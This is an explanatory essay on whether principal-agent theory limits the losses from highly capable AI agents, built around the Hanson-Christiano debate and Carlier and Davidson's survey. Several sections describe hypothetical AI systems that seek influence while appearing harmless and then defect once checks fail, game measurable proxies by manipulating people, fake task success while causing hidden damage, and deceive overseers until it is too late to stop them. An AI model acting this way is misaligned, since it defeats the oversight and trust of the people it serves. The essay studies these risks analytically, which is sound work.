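# Does agency theory show that the losses from self-interested agents stay limited when the agents are very capable?

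## What agency rents are, and what "bounded" can mean

The principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, whose interests differ from its own and whose knowledge or conduct it cannot fully observe. Examples include shareholders and the manager of their firm, a landlord and a tenant farmer, an insurer and a driver it covers, and a company and an AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks for it).

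Agency theory is the branch of economics that studies what contract the principal should offer and how much the principal still loses under the best one. The economist Robin Hanson brought the theory into the dispute over AI risk with *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), arguing that models with perfectly rational agents typically yield only modest losses. His critics replied that those models leave out the features that matter. Judging between them requires knowing what the losses consist of and what it would mean for them to stay limited.

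### What the principal cannot see

A conflict of interest causes losses only when the agent also has private information. Laffont and Martimort (2001) point out in *The Theory of Incentives I* that if the agent had different aims but no private information, the principal could write a contract that controlled it perfectly. Private information takes two forms. Under hidden action, which economists also call moral hazard, the principal sees the result but not what the agent did to produce it. Under hidden information, the agent knows something relevant that the principal does not, such as its own costs.

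An agent can profit from hidden information by misrepresenting it. Suppose a principal wants ten units of some good and cannot tell whether the supplier's cost is 2 or 3 per unit. An offer must pay at least 30 for a high-cost supplier to accept it, and a low-cost supplier who takes the same offer makes a profit of at least 10. In general, the low-cost supplier's gain equals the gap in unit cost times the quantity the principal orders from the high-cost type, so the principal will often order less from a supplier who claims high costs.

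That gain of 10 is an agency rent. Economists use "rent" to mean payment beyond the least someone would accept to do a job, and an agent receives an agency rent because the principal cannot see everything it knows or does.

### A worked example

In an example of hidden action, a task is worth 100 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent can work or coast. Working costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The principal sees only whether the task succeeded. The agent cares only about its average return and would accept any deal that leaves it no worse off than declining. The principal can never make the agent hand over money, so the lowest possible payment is zero. Economists call this condition limited liability.

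Suppose first that the principal could watch the agent and dictate what it does. The principal would pay 10 for work and nothing for coasting, and would keep 80 − 10 = 70 on average. This is the first best, the benchmark for everything that follows. If the agent coasted for no pay, the principal would get 40, so the work is worth paying for.

Now suppose the principal cannot see whether the agent works. A flat wage fails because the agent would collect it and coast, so the principal has to pay a bonus *b* for success instead. An agent that works expects 0.8*b* − 10, and one that coasts expects 0.4*b*. Working is the better choice only if the difference in expected bonus, 0.4*b*, covers the cost of 10, so the smallest sufficient bonus is 10/(0.8 − 0.4) = 25. Expected pay is then 0.8 × 25 = 20, of which 10 compensates the agent for its effort and 10 is rent. The principal keeps 60 in expectation.

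The agency loss is how much less the principal gets than it would in the first best, where it is perfectly informed, whether or not the agent gains the difference. In this example the loss is 70 − 60 = 10, and the agent gains all of it.

Write $c$ for the cost of effort, $p_H$ for the chance of success with effort and $p_L$ for the chance without. The formula, which Laffont and Martimort derive for an agent with no assets, is

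$$\text{rent} = \frac{p_L \, c}{p_H - p_L}$$

The bonus, $c/(p_H - p_L)$, has to make up for the agent's cost of effort, $c$. The denominator measures how much effort raises the chance of success, and so how strongly a success indicates that the agent worked. If effort barely changes that chance, the bonus has to be very large to make working worthwhile. The remaining term, $p_L$, is the chance that an agent who makes no effort succeeds and collects the bonus anyway, so the rent equals what the agent could expect to earn without working. If $p_L$ were zero, a success would prove that the agent had worked, and the rent would be zero.

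The $c$ in the formula can represent something other than the cost of effort. Laffont and Martimort also model a manager who can pick a bad project because it brings private perks, and there $c$ is the size of the perks. The bonus can also be something other than money. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, suggest replacing an AI agent's wage with computing power. Its rent is then whatever extra computing power it can use for its own purposes.

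### Losses that nobody pockets

There can be an agency loss even when the agent earns no rent. If the prize for success falls from 100 to 40 and nothing else changes, the first best is 32 − 10 = 22. The principal would get 0.8 × 15 = 12 by paying the bonus of 25, and 16 by paying nothing and letting the agent coast, so it lets the agent coast. The agent's rent is then zero, and the agency loss is 6, the net value of the effort the agent doesn't make. The principal also lets the agent coast at every other prize between 25 and 50, even though the effort would be worth its cost.

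A risk-averse agent causes another loss of this kind, even when the principal can fine it. Laffont and Martimort give a formula for one simple form of risk aversion. With the example's cost and odds, and their risk parameter set at 0.05, the agent would work for a fixed 12.5 if the principal could observe its work. If the principal instead rewards success and fines failure, the agent needs 15 on average. The extra 2.5 compensates it for the risk and leaves it no better off than if it had turned the job down.

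Hanson uses "agency failure" to mean getting less of what one wants from an agent, even one that earns no extra rent. Agency loss has the same meaning here. The distinction between rent and loss matters for AI because a small rent does not prove that the loss is small.

### Where the rent comes from

In 2020 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, asked Carlier and Davidson why imperfect monitoring should produce any rent at all. If agents compete for the job, Dai argued, they should bid their pay down until no rent remains. And if the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it should be able to push the agent down to the least it would accept. Carlier and Davidson corrected their text in response. It now says only that AI agents "could" get some rents, and a footnote credits Dai.

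Dai was right that diverging interests and poor monitoring are not enough. In the worked example, the principal already makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the agent still earns a rent of 10. Competition does not remove the rent either. If a second, identical agent offered to do the job for a bonus of 20, it would expect 16 − 10 = 6 from working and 8 from coasting. It would therefore coast, and the principal would keep 0.4 × 80 = 32 instead of 60. The second agent could promise to work, but the principal could not check. The principal does better to reject the lower bid, much as a firm may pay above the going wage so that its staff have something to lose.

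The agent keeps the rent because its liability is limited. Suppose the principal can charge the agent 10 for a failure and pay it 15 for a success. The gap is still 25, so the agent still works, but its average pay is now 12 − 2 = 10, exactly its cost. The rent is gone, and the principal gets its first best of 70. The rent in this example falls by one for each unit the agent can be liable for, until it reaches zero at 10.

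| Arrangement | Does the agent work? | Average pay | Agent's net gain | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal observes effort, pays 10 for it | yes | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Bonus 25, no fine | yes | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| Bonus 21, fine 4 | yes | 16 | 6 | 64 |
| Bonus 15, fine 10 | yes | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Bonus 20, no fine | no | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| No bonus, no fine | no | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Competition among agents can reduce the rent when they have savings to stake. Identical bidders with savings would each pay up to 10 for the job with the bonus of 25. This fee has the same effect as the fine, since an agent that paid 10 up front is down 10 if it fails and up 15 if it succeeds. If the bidders differ, the principal can also pick the one with the smallest incentive problem, for instance one able to stake 4 over one able to stake nothing. Competition among employers can remove the rent by improving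 the agent's alternatives. If the agent could clear 10 elsewhere, the bonus of 25 would give it only the minimum it would accept, so the rent would be zero under the same contract.

Contracts commonly limit liability. Sappington, in *Limited Liability Contracts*, lists bankruptcy clauses, terms that permit breach under stated conditions, and corporate charters that cap a shareholder's loss at the value of the shares. He studies a risk-neutral agent that signs a contract, then learns how productive its effort will be, then decides how much to produce. If the principal could hold the agent to the contract whatever happened, it would in effect sell the agent the business for a fixed fee, and output would be efficient. The fixed fee no longer works if the agent may quit after learning that its productivity is low. The principal then does best to ask for less than the efficient output in most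 of the less productive states, because asking for the efficient amount there would raise what it must pay in the more productive ones. In his two-state example, this cuts output in the less productive state from 1/2 to 2/7 and the agent's gain in the more productive state from 3/16 to 3/49.

An AI agent that owns nothing is like the worker without savings, unless its designers can make it lose something it values when it fails. Whether they can is partly a technical question, and agency models take the answer as given. The models also assume that a court will enforce any contract the two parties sign.

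### Agency rent and monopoly rent

An agency rent is different from a monopoly rent, which an agent earns because it faces too few rivals. Suppose, in the example, that the principal can see the agent's effort perfectly, but only one agent can do the task and it sets its own price. It can charge nearly 80 for work that costs it 10, and so take nearly the whole surplus of 70. Better monitoring would not reduce this rent, but a second agent of equal skill would, because the two would underbid each other until the price reached 10.

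The agency rent of 10 behaves in the opposite way: competition from identical penniless rivals doesn't reduce it, but a camera in the workshop eliminates it. An AI agent could collect both kinds of rent if it had no close substitute and did work that nobody could check. Cheap copying of AI systems could reduce monopoly rents directly, but it could reduce agency rents only to the extent that copies can put up a stake, differ in how easily the principal can motivate them, or help the principal see what the others did.

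### Three senses of "bounded"

Someone who claims that agency losses are bounded may mean that the share of the possible gain lost is bounded. In the worked example, that share is 10 out of 70, or a seventh. Hanson finds it plausible that as agents do more, the value they create and the value lost to agency problems grow roughly in proportion. If so, the lost share stays about the same while the absolute loss rises.

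Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2010) prove a bound in this sense in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*. They compare the largest total that principal and agent could produce together with the total they actually produce when liability is limited. If the agent has two levels of effort to choose from, the largest possible total is at most twice the actual one. In the worked example, the gap is widest when the prize is about 50. The largest possible total is then 30, but the principal can do no better than let the agent coast, and gets 20. With *n* levels of effort, the worst-case ratio is exactly *n*. The theorem requires that better results always be stronger evidence of more effort, and that more effort always raise the total. It also counts rent as a transfer between the parties, so the original example, where the agent works and collects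 10, involves no loss by this measure. The limit loosens with every action added to the agent's list, and Balmaceda and colleagues interpret the number of actions as a measure of the agent's discretion.

A different claim is that the principal cannot end up worse off than under its fallback, which is either not delegating or delegating without incentives. In the worked example, the principal gets nothing if it doesn't delegate, 40 if it delegates without incentives, and 60 under the contract it chooses. Standard models guarantee this floor by assuming that the principal knows every action open to the agent and can work out what each contract would lead to. Such a principal can always pay nothing and get 40, so it will never choose a contract that leaves it with less. The floor follows from what the principal knows and is little evidence of how agents behave.

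The principal's payoff has no such floor if the principal doesn't know every action the agent can take. Suppose the agent has a third action that the principal has never thought of. It costs the agent nothing, makes the task look certain to succeed, and breaks something else worth 200. The agent collects 25 for sure, more than the 10 it would clear by working, and the principal is left with 100 − 25 − 200 = −125. Carlier and Davidson put the older accident scenarios of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in this class, where the harm comes while the agent does the task the principal gave it.

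"Bounded" can also apply to losses that occur after the task, when the agent uses what it has gained. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an employee who spends her earnings on a gun and later shoots her employer. The harm from the shooting is not agency rent. Paul Christiano, the AI alignment researcher whose scenario Hanson was criticizing, told them he worried about what AI systems might later do with wealth gained from ordinary rents, including the share of influence over the future that people would lose to them. In the worked example, a thousand such tasks would leave the principal with about 60,000 and the agent with about 10,000. Both would be richer than when they started, but the model doesn't cover how either uses those gains.

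## The exchange of 2019 and 2020

Hanson was answering Christiano's essay *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019, a few weeks before Hanson's post. Christiano wanted to replace the stereotyped picture of AI catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. He expected trouble to build up while companies and governments used AI widely for ordinary work, and he described this in two parts.

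### Christiano's essay

The first part depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice can't use trial and error, because no quick signal shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano's other pairs include reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and increasing one's wealth on paper versus increasing one's real control over resources. The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can test an enormous number of strategies against a score.

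Christiano expects people to respond by rewarding AI systems on measurable proxies for what they want, such as profit as a measure of the value a company delivers to its customers, or a low number of complaints as a measure of good policing. These proxies work for a time, but he thinks companies eventually raise their profits mainly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. At first people notice the problems and repair the proxies. Later the repairs become too hard for human reasoning, and people have to leave those to trial and error as well. He describes no clear moment at which things go wrong. A country that slows down falls behind the others, and "people really will be getting richer for a while." In the short run, he writes, the process looks much like corporate lobbying or principal–agent problems in human institutions.

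In the second part, some AI systems want influence for themselves. Training tries many ways for a system to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence and understood its situation would also score well, since doing the job well is a good way to gain influence. The score alone therefore cannot distinguish it from a system that simply does what its makers intended. Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he worried because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. He was somewhat reassured that training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goal before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. On balance, he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default.

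In Christiano's scenario, checks on these systems work only while whoever runs the checks can outthink them. At first the systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Once society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together, their conduct changes because they gain more by positioning themselves for the aftermath than by cooperating. Christiano thinks this change would probably come during some other crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. Like the agent in a standard contract model, these systems behave well as long as they benefit from doing so, but the principal eventually loses the ability to provide that incentive.

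### Hanson's argument from the literature

Hanson had argued with Yudkowsky for years about a different scenario, in which a small and obscure AI system improves itself so fast that it takes over the world within days. He objected mainly that economists who study growth find most innovation to be small, gradual and spread over many industries. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on 10 April 2019, he again drew on economic research, this time using work on agency to argue against Christiano.

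He first set aside what he considered an old worry, that AI agents more useful than people might earn more, save, and in time own most of the world's capital. That could happen without any agency problem. He thought Christiano's essay was new in claiming that agency losses would grow so much faster than the gains from AI that people would end up catastrophically worse off.

Hanson's case against this starts from his rule of thumb that agency losses grow roughly in proportion to value, so people still gain from each improvement. People would end up worse off only if losses outgrew gains, and he knew of no support for that in the academic work on agency.

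He then listed what economists have found to make agency relations harder. The list includes information and actions that the agent can hide from the principal and from other agents, noisy measures of results, impatience, aversion to risk, agents who are hard to replace, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another, but it does not include intelligence. Economists usually assume that the agent reasons perfectly in every situation, and their models still typically produce modest rents. If a perfectly rational agent were enough to cause disaster, those models should already show it.

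This is the best argument in the post, but it depends on the phrase "all else equal," which Hanson attaches to the claim that economists have not found smarter agents more problematic. A more capable AI agent might hide its actions better, have fewer close substitutes and coordinate more easily with copies of itself, and Hanson lists all three as difficulties. Even if he is right that intelligence does no harm by itself, a more intelligent agent could still be harder to manage.

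He asked readers to imagine a rich child of twelve, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He wrote that it is far from obvious that the child does worse on average by choosing a more capable agent, or when the whole pool of candidates becomes more capable. He suspected the opposite. The example is important because the child is a principal who understands much less than the agent does, and the models he relied on include no such principal.

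Hanson allowed that the relation between people and AI agents might be special. But he thought that anyone who considers it radically different from the cases in the literature should have to argue for that, and he noted that Google Scholar listed 234,000 papers under "principal-agent." He added that even an unusually severe problem wouldn't justify trying to solve it long before anyone knew the details of the AI systems. This point about timing doesn't depend on agency theory, and it is much weaker now that there are AI agents to study.

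### The comments under the post

Christiano replied that economists model the principal as infinitely smart too. A standard model therefore describes two perfect reasoners, one of whom has information that the other lacks, rather than a weak principal facing a strong agent.

He also thought that most researchers in the field would treat a gap in intelligence as a gap in information. Many models give the agent "private" information that the principal could in theory have deduced. In the worked example of the agent who can work or coast, suppose a log records everything the agent does but is too long and technical for the principal to follow. A principal who could interpret the log would know whether the agent had worked, and would pay 10 for the work. One who can't interpret it pays 20 on average, the same as a principal with no log, so the agent collects a rent of 10 even though it hides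 nothing.

Hanson answered that only particular kinds of information cause agency losses, such as information about the agent's ability and effort, and that he saw no obvious reason to expect smarter agents to have much more of it. He also said that in human experience, smarter agents don't seem to be worse agents. The unreadable log is a counterexample to his first point, because the principal can't learn from it how much effort the agent made, which is one of the kinds of information he named. How often people will be unable to follow what AI agents do is an empirical question that can't be settled with a model.

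Christiano's analogy doesn't produce a catastrophe either, and he didn't say it would. He expected models with limited reasoners to show losses similar to those from ordinary hidden information. A principal that knows it can't read the log, and knows what the agent might be doing, can still offer the bonus of 25 and keep 60.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that standard agency models rule out catastrophe by assuming a rational principal, who always does at least as well by delegating as by keeping control. These models can't represent an AI agent that leaves people worse off than they would have been without it, however likely that outcome is, so its absence from the models is no evidence against it. Shah claimed only that the outcome was conceivable. He thought the natural way to fit AI into agency theory was to make the principal less rational than the agent.

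Shah also guessed that economists take for granted the norms, laws and institutions that constrain both parties, and that these might not constrain a sufficiently powerful AI agent. Hanson replied that the literature usually doesn't model norms and laws. Another commenter pointed out that a model can depend on the law without having a variable for it. If the model predicts well only in places where courts work, working courts are one of its assumptions.

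Hanson told both critics that economists have some models in which a boundedly rational principal faces a perfectly rational agent, and that these "don't display huge added agency rents." He said that anyone who thought a gap in intelligence creates large agency problems should offer a concrete model that shows it. This was his most direct answer to the objection and the easiest to check, since it referred to particular papers.

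Christiano also changed the story of the child monarch. He wrote that the child is worse off when the king next door acquires much smarter advisers, because keeping up then forces the child to hand over more and more decisions that it can no longer follow. Hanson wanted a concrete model of that too, in which both rivals lose when the pool of agents improves. Such a result would not be strange, since in an arms race each side gains by arming, whatever the other does, and both can end up worse off than if neither had armed. But the result requires at least two competing principals, and the basic contract model has only one.

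The two men also disagreed about what Christiano feared. Christiano said he had described people gradually losing any real influence over where society goes, much like the old worry about AI agents owning most of the capital. Hanson thought the essay was plainly about agency failures, since it described systems that seem to help people while manipulating them and pursuing what people measure instead of what they want. The essay gives some support to both readings, since it describes people growing richer for a while but also companies turning to extortion and theft.

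One participant suggested that Hanson and Christiano were comparing different futures. Ten years earlier, Hanson had likened a world of vastly more capable robots to a country one chooses to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mostly needs the inhabitants to respect property rights. On that view, people should avoid war or a breakdown of property rights, and a comfortable place at the edge of a very rich universe is a good result. Christiano was comparing that outcome with a future still shaped by human values. He also thought property rights in space were so weak that people who fell far behind would probably lose their influence over the stars, even if their own output grew. Hanson expected people to define and protect such rights once they became useful.

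### Armstrong's reply and a common misreading

Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, replied in May 2019 with *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*. He pointed to regents and advisers who had deposed their rulers, and argued that economists see only modest losses because they study settings where institutions punish the worst abuses. He thought Hanson's conclusion depended entirely on institutions or rivals being able to restrain AI agents. Hanson answered that a few historical examples are hardly evidence that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter.

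A reader of Armstrong's post questioned whether the average was the right quantity, and described Christiano's concern as the probability that at least one powerful AI system turns dangerous. More capable agents might make the successes better and the failures worse, so the typical principal could gain from them while the risk of a catastrophe rose. Hanson's rule that losses grow in proportion to value describes typical cases and doesn't rule this out.

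Christiano and Shah accepted that the agent in the models is perfectly rational, although people sometimes summarize these replies as a complaint that economists model agents who reason badly. Their complaint about rationality was that the principal is perfectly rational too. The models limit the agent by restricting what it can do. One comment under Armstrong's post described the usual agent as "unboundedly-rational" but with an extremely limited set of actions. Even a genius in the worked example could only work or coast, and would pick whichever paid more. A capable AI agent is worrying largely because it might find further options, but in a standard model the economist writes down all the options, and lets the principal know them, before the analysis begins.

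Hanson had said that economists have not found smarter agents more problematic. The same comment pointed out that this would also be true if nobody had looked. A model in which every agent is perfectly rational can't be used to compare a smarter agent with a less smart one.

### The search for Hanson's models

Hanson had said that models with limited principals existed. Readers asked him to name them when the research group AI Impacts published *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) on 13 November. In the interview, held on 5 September, Hanson said that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk.

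In a forum discussion of the interview, one commenter said that the results Hanson described seemed very counterintuitive. The commenter thought that the models probably made assumptions that wouldn't hold between people and highly capable AI, and that it would help to see the models. Hanson replied with a Google Scholar search for "principal agent." The commenter explained that the question was about specific models, and that the five review papers Hanson had linked in his original post contained none of the right kind. Hanson then sent a narrower search that added "bounded rationality," along with links to two journal articles and a thesis.

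The commenter reported that none of the three covered the disputed case, a limited principal with a perfectly rational agent. Each either paired a limited agent with a perfectly rational principal or gave both parties the same limits.

Another reader, who had also searched without success, illustrated the disagreement with an extreme case. An AI agent far smarter than its principal, which cared only about making as many paperclips as possible, would destroy nearly everything of value. Someone who says that agency problems get little worse with smarter agents seems to be denying that. The reader granted that the case might be unlikely and used it only to show where the disagreement lay. Another participant, who had asked several economists, could offer only work that came close to the question, such as a paper about delegating to an agent who knows more about the world than the principal does.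 In models where the two parties start from different beliefs, the agent typically had the false one.

The models may exist even though these readers didn't find them. But Hanson had offered such models as his answer to the charge that economists assume away the principal's limits, and without them that charge remains unanswered.

### Carlier and Davidson's survey

In February 2020, Carlier and Davidson published *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, which took up the question more thoroughly. After what they call extensive searching, including conversations with several contract theorists, they found two papers in which the principal's reasoning is more limited than the agent's.

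They thought few models limited the principal's reasoning because economists who study limited reasoning often want to know how a sophisticated firm exploits an individual's mistakes, and in those models the firm is the principal. Takuro Yamashita, a microeconomist they consulted, said that economists could certainly limit the principal but by and large hadn't, because of the questions they were asking. A review of behavioral contract theory, the branch that uses findings from psychology, also says that researchers almost always give the psychological quirks to the agent and leave the principal fully rational.

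A note recommending the paper to readers of the forum LessWrong fairly pointed out that Carlier and Davidson don't describe how they searched. Nobody can repeat the search or see what it might have missed, and much of their conclusion rests on not having found things. Still, the review, Yamashita and the readers who had questioned Hanson all agree with them, and Hanson's objections to the paper were about other points.

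They ranked five difficulties with applying the literature to AI, starting with the most serious.

| Rank | Difficulty | Why it matters, according to Carlier and Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models rarely pair a weak principal with a more capable agent | No large literature covers the gap in intelligence that AI risk involves |
| 2 | Results depend heavily on each model's details | Findings need not carry over to a new situation |
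| 3 | Rents are too narrow a measure | An AI scenario can go badly without high rents |
| 4 | Models assume that someone enforces contracts | The assumption fails if AI agents are too powerful to punish |
| 5 | Models assume that the agent works for pay | Probably little, since other resources can replace the wage |

The second difficulty is more damaging to Hanson's argument than its rank suggests. Carlier and Davidson quote a leading textbook, *Contract Theory*, which says that even the basic problem of hidden action allows very few general results about the best contract. Applied economists get sharper results by adding structure to suit the case they are studying. If so, thousands of models of salesmen, managers and insurers needn't add up to a general finding that agency losses are modest. For the same reason, no one can derive a catastrophe from general agency theory, and Carlier and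 Davidson conclude that there is no generic answer to how large AI agents' rents will be.

Armstrong had treated enforcement as the decisive issue, but they listed it fourth. They argued that contracts with AI agents should be enforceable while the agents are about as smart as people, or where other powerful AI systems do the enforcing. They also argued that people would promptly stop using AI agents that they couldn't hold to contracts. A commenter doubted this, since an AI agent might deceive people until it was too late to stop, or people might accept small losses for the sake of the benefits.

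Their main reason for thinking that Hanson's critique fails was that Christiano says he wasn't making the claim Hanson criticized. Hanson had shown that the literature doesn't support extremely high agency rents. But when they asked Christiano whether his scenario implied such rents, he said it didn't. Ordinary rents are enough for the harm he fears. He compared the scenario to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

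They thought Hanson's reading was reasonable, because some phrases in the essay suggest that things get worse in absolute terms. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, seems to have read it the same way, and told them about an objection that doesn't depend on agency models. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have apparently relied on more and more proxies and optimized them harder and harder, and life has kept getting better. That is real evidence against the essay's first part, but it comes from a period when people could still notice a failing proxy and replace it, and Christiano's prediction is about what happens once they can't.

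Carlier and Davidson found the literature no more useful on accidents of the kind that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, because the models nearly always assume that no surprises occur. Daniel Garrett, another microeconomist they consulted, warned them not to conclude from the literature that such outcomes cannot happen.

They did think economists could learn something by building new models for Christiano's scenario. Rents should rise if AI agents become harder to monitor or take on more complex tasks, and fall if AI agents are so easy to copy that they compete fiercely with each other. The size of those rents matters because, on the current path, AI agents would become rich only through rents. Hanson and Christiano agreed on this. Hanson compared AI agents to slaves, whose wages above subsistence mostly went to their owners.

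### Hanson's objections to the survey

Hanson complained in the comments that Carlier and Davidson had misstated him by writing that, in his view, the literature provides strong evidence against rents as high as Christiano's scenario seemed to need. He said he had claimed only that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI radically different from the cases in the literature. He also said that thousands of critiques reject economic theory because it rests on unproven and often false assumptions, to which its conclusions are sensitive. He thought critics could say this of any theory in any field, so it was no reason to distrust this one.

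One of the two replied that they hadn't been dismissing economic theory. They had meant that existing agency models describe other situations, and they expected new models to show something about AI agents' rents.

Hanson is right that every theory simplifies, but whether a simplification does harm depends on the question. Economists lose little by assuming that the principal knows every possible action when they study how to pay a salesman. They can't use that assumption to study whether an agent could do something its principal never thought of, because it rules that out from the start.

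The burden of argument also depends on how closely the new case resembles the old ones. The literature does create a presumption that losses stay modest when an AI agent does a well-understood job for a principal who can roughly follow what it is doing. But only two papers were relevant to an AI agent much more capable than its principal, too few to shift much of the burden.

His other objection was harder to answer. Real principals, he wrote, surely overlook many things that their agents can do. If models that leave this out failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had every reason to add it. He concluded that anyone who worries about AI must hold either that people will overlook far more with AI agents than with human ones, or that modeling what principals overlook would be a real contribution to agency theory. In the second case, it was up to them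 to make that contribution.

They replied that, according to the economists they had consulted, such models teach little because their conclusions follow almost immediately from their assumptions. Hanson answered that the same is true of supply and demand, and that simple models can still be useful. His opponent then conceded that the accident scenario implies oversights on a very different scale from ordinary human ones, and that this counts against it for someone judging from past trends. But the scenario would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence. By this point the two sides disagreed about how fast and how far AI would surpass people, which agency theory doesn't address.

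### Later statements

Shah made the survey the headline item in issue 88 of his *Alignment Newsletter*, on 27 February 2020. That July, in a question thread Garfinkel hosted, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a reader asked him whether he still considered Hanson's critique worth exploring in more detail. Garfinkel replied that there was more thinking to be done, but that Carlier and Davidson had done good work and he was "pretty persuaded" by their conclusion. His view carries some weight because he had his own doubts about Christiano's scenario.

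Hanson still held his view in 2023, when the writer Richard Hanania interviewed him for a podcast episode, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*. According to its summary, the episode explains why one needn't worry all that much about the principal–agent problem with AI. In the edited transcript, which Hanania published as *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson's main example is the corporation. He calls any ordinary corporation a superintelligence of sorts, since it can do far more than any one person. Corporations have goals, and he says they seem reasonably well aligned with the rest of society.

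Hanson also says that in practice people give an assistant brief instructions, look at the result, and correct any misunderstandings. This method fails only if the employer has to get every instruction right in advance, which he thinks would require an AI system to grow so fast that nobody could intervene. He expects organizations to test and monitor the systems they run. Other AI agents of similar ability would limit what any one agent could do, unless only one existed.

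Corporations are a better comparison than the child monarch in one respect, because customers and small shareholders deal every day with something more capable than themselves, and most of them gain from it. But courts, regulators and competitors restrain corporations, and the people in them can be fired or prosecuted. Their record therefore supports Hanson's view of AI agents that face similar restraints, but it isn't evidence against Armstrong's objection that the restraints might fail.

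In the same interview Hanson put the chance that a fast AI takeoff ends the world at under 1 percent. That estimate covers Yudkowsky's scenario but not the gradual loss of influence in the first part of Christiano's essay. According to Hanania, Hanson predicts that artificial life will eventually conquer the earth and that the planet's future rulers are unlikely to resemble us much. This is close to the outcome Christiano called "going out with a whimper."

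## Standard contract models when the agent becomes more capable

Hanson's critics traced the modest losses in agency models to three assumptions: the principal reasons perfectly, it knows every action the agent can take, and a court enforces the contract. Even if all three hold, making the agent more capable has no single effect in these models. It can change any of the numbers that go into the contract, and some of these changes help the principal while others hurt it.

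### Varying the worked example

In the worked example, the principal wins a prize of 100 with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.4 if it coasts. Working costs the agent 10. Each row below changes one feature of the job, and the principal then chooses its best contract again.

| What changes | Smallest bonus that buys effort | Rent at that bonus | Principal's best payoff | First best | Agency loss |
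|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Prize and cost of effort both double | 50 | 20 | 120 | 140 | 20 |
| Effort costs 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| Careful work always succeeds | 16.7 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 90 | 6.7 |
| Coasting succeeds half the time | 33.3 | 16.7 | 53.3 | 70 | 16.7 |
| Coasting succeeds with a chance of 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60, paying nothing | 70 | 10 |

If the prize and the cost of effort both double, the other amounts double too, and the lost share stays at a seventh. This fits Hanson's rule of thumb that losses grow in proportion to value, but only because the cost of effort grows with the prize. If the prize alone doubles, the rent stays at 10, since the bonus only has to make up for what the agent gives up by working. If the prize doubles and the cost of effort rises fourfold to 40, the principal gets 80 whether it pays for effort or lets the agent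 coast. It therefore loses 40 of a first best of 120, or a third.

Which case fits an AI agent depends on how it could gain from misbehaving. If it can only save computing power by doing sloppy work, it gains about the same amount however valuable the task is, but if it can divert some of the resources it manages, it gains more as it manages more.

When careful work becomes easier for the agent or more likely to succeed, the principal benefits and the loss shrinks. Better careless work can hurt the principal and increase the loss. If an AI agent's hasty drafts pass 50% of the time instead of 40%, a success is weaker evidence of care, so the bonus has to rise and the principal's payoff falls from 60 to 53.3. The payoff is lowest, at about 51.7, when careless work succeeds about 52% of the time. Beyond that, the principal does better to stop paying for effort, and its payoff rises as careless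 work improves.

Hanson doubted that a child monarch would do worse on average by choosing more capable agents. In the example, even an adult principal would choose an agent whose careless work succeeds less often over one whose careless work succeeds half the time. This doesn't refute a claim about averages, but it shows that the claim needs evidence about which abilities improve.

The fallback caps all these losses. A principal that finds effort too expensive can stop paying for it, and then loses only the effort's net value, which is 30 in the original example. The agency loss is therefore the smaller of that net value and the rent that would buy the effort. Greater capability can raise either one.

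### When the agent knows more than the principal

Christiano suggested treating a gap in intelligence as a gap in information, and Hanson answered that only particular kinds of information cause losses. The supplier with hidden costs gives some support to both views. Suppose the principal wants ten units, each worth 5 to it. Half of suppliers can make a unit for 2, and the other half need 3. If the principal offers 30 for all ten, either kind of supplier will accept, and the principal keeps 20. If it knew each supplier's cost, it would keep 25 on average, so it loses an average of 5 by not knowing.

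Now suppose the suppliers become more capable. If everyone's unit cost falls by 1, the principal offers 20, keeps 30, and still loses 5 compared with a first best of 35. The principal gets the whole improvement because it knows about it. If only the better suppliers improve, from 2 to 1, the principal cannot tell which ones they are. It still pays 30 and keeps 20, so the better suppliers keep the whole improvement and the average loss doubles to 10. The loss grows no further, because once the better suppliers' cost falls below 1, the principal does better by offering only that cost and going without the goods whenever it meets a high-cost supplier.

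Hanson is therefore right that an agent's extra ability does not by itself make the principal worse off. Christiano's analogy applies when the principal can't tell how much better the agent has become. This is likely with AI systems whose developers have to test them to find out what they can do.

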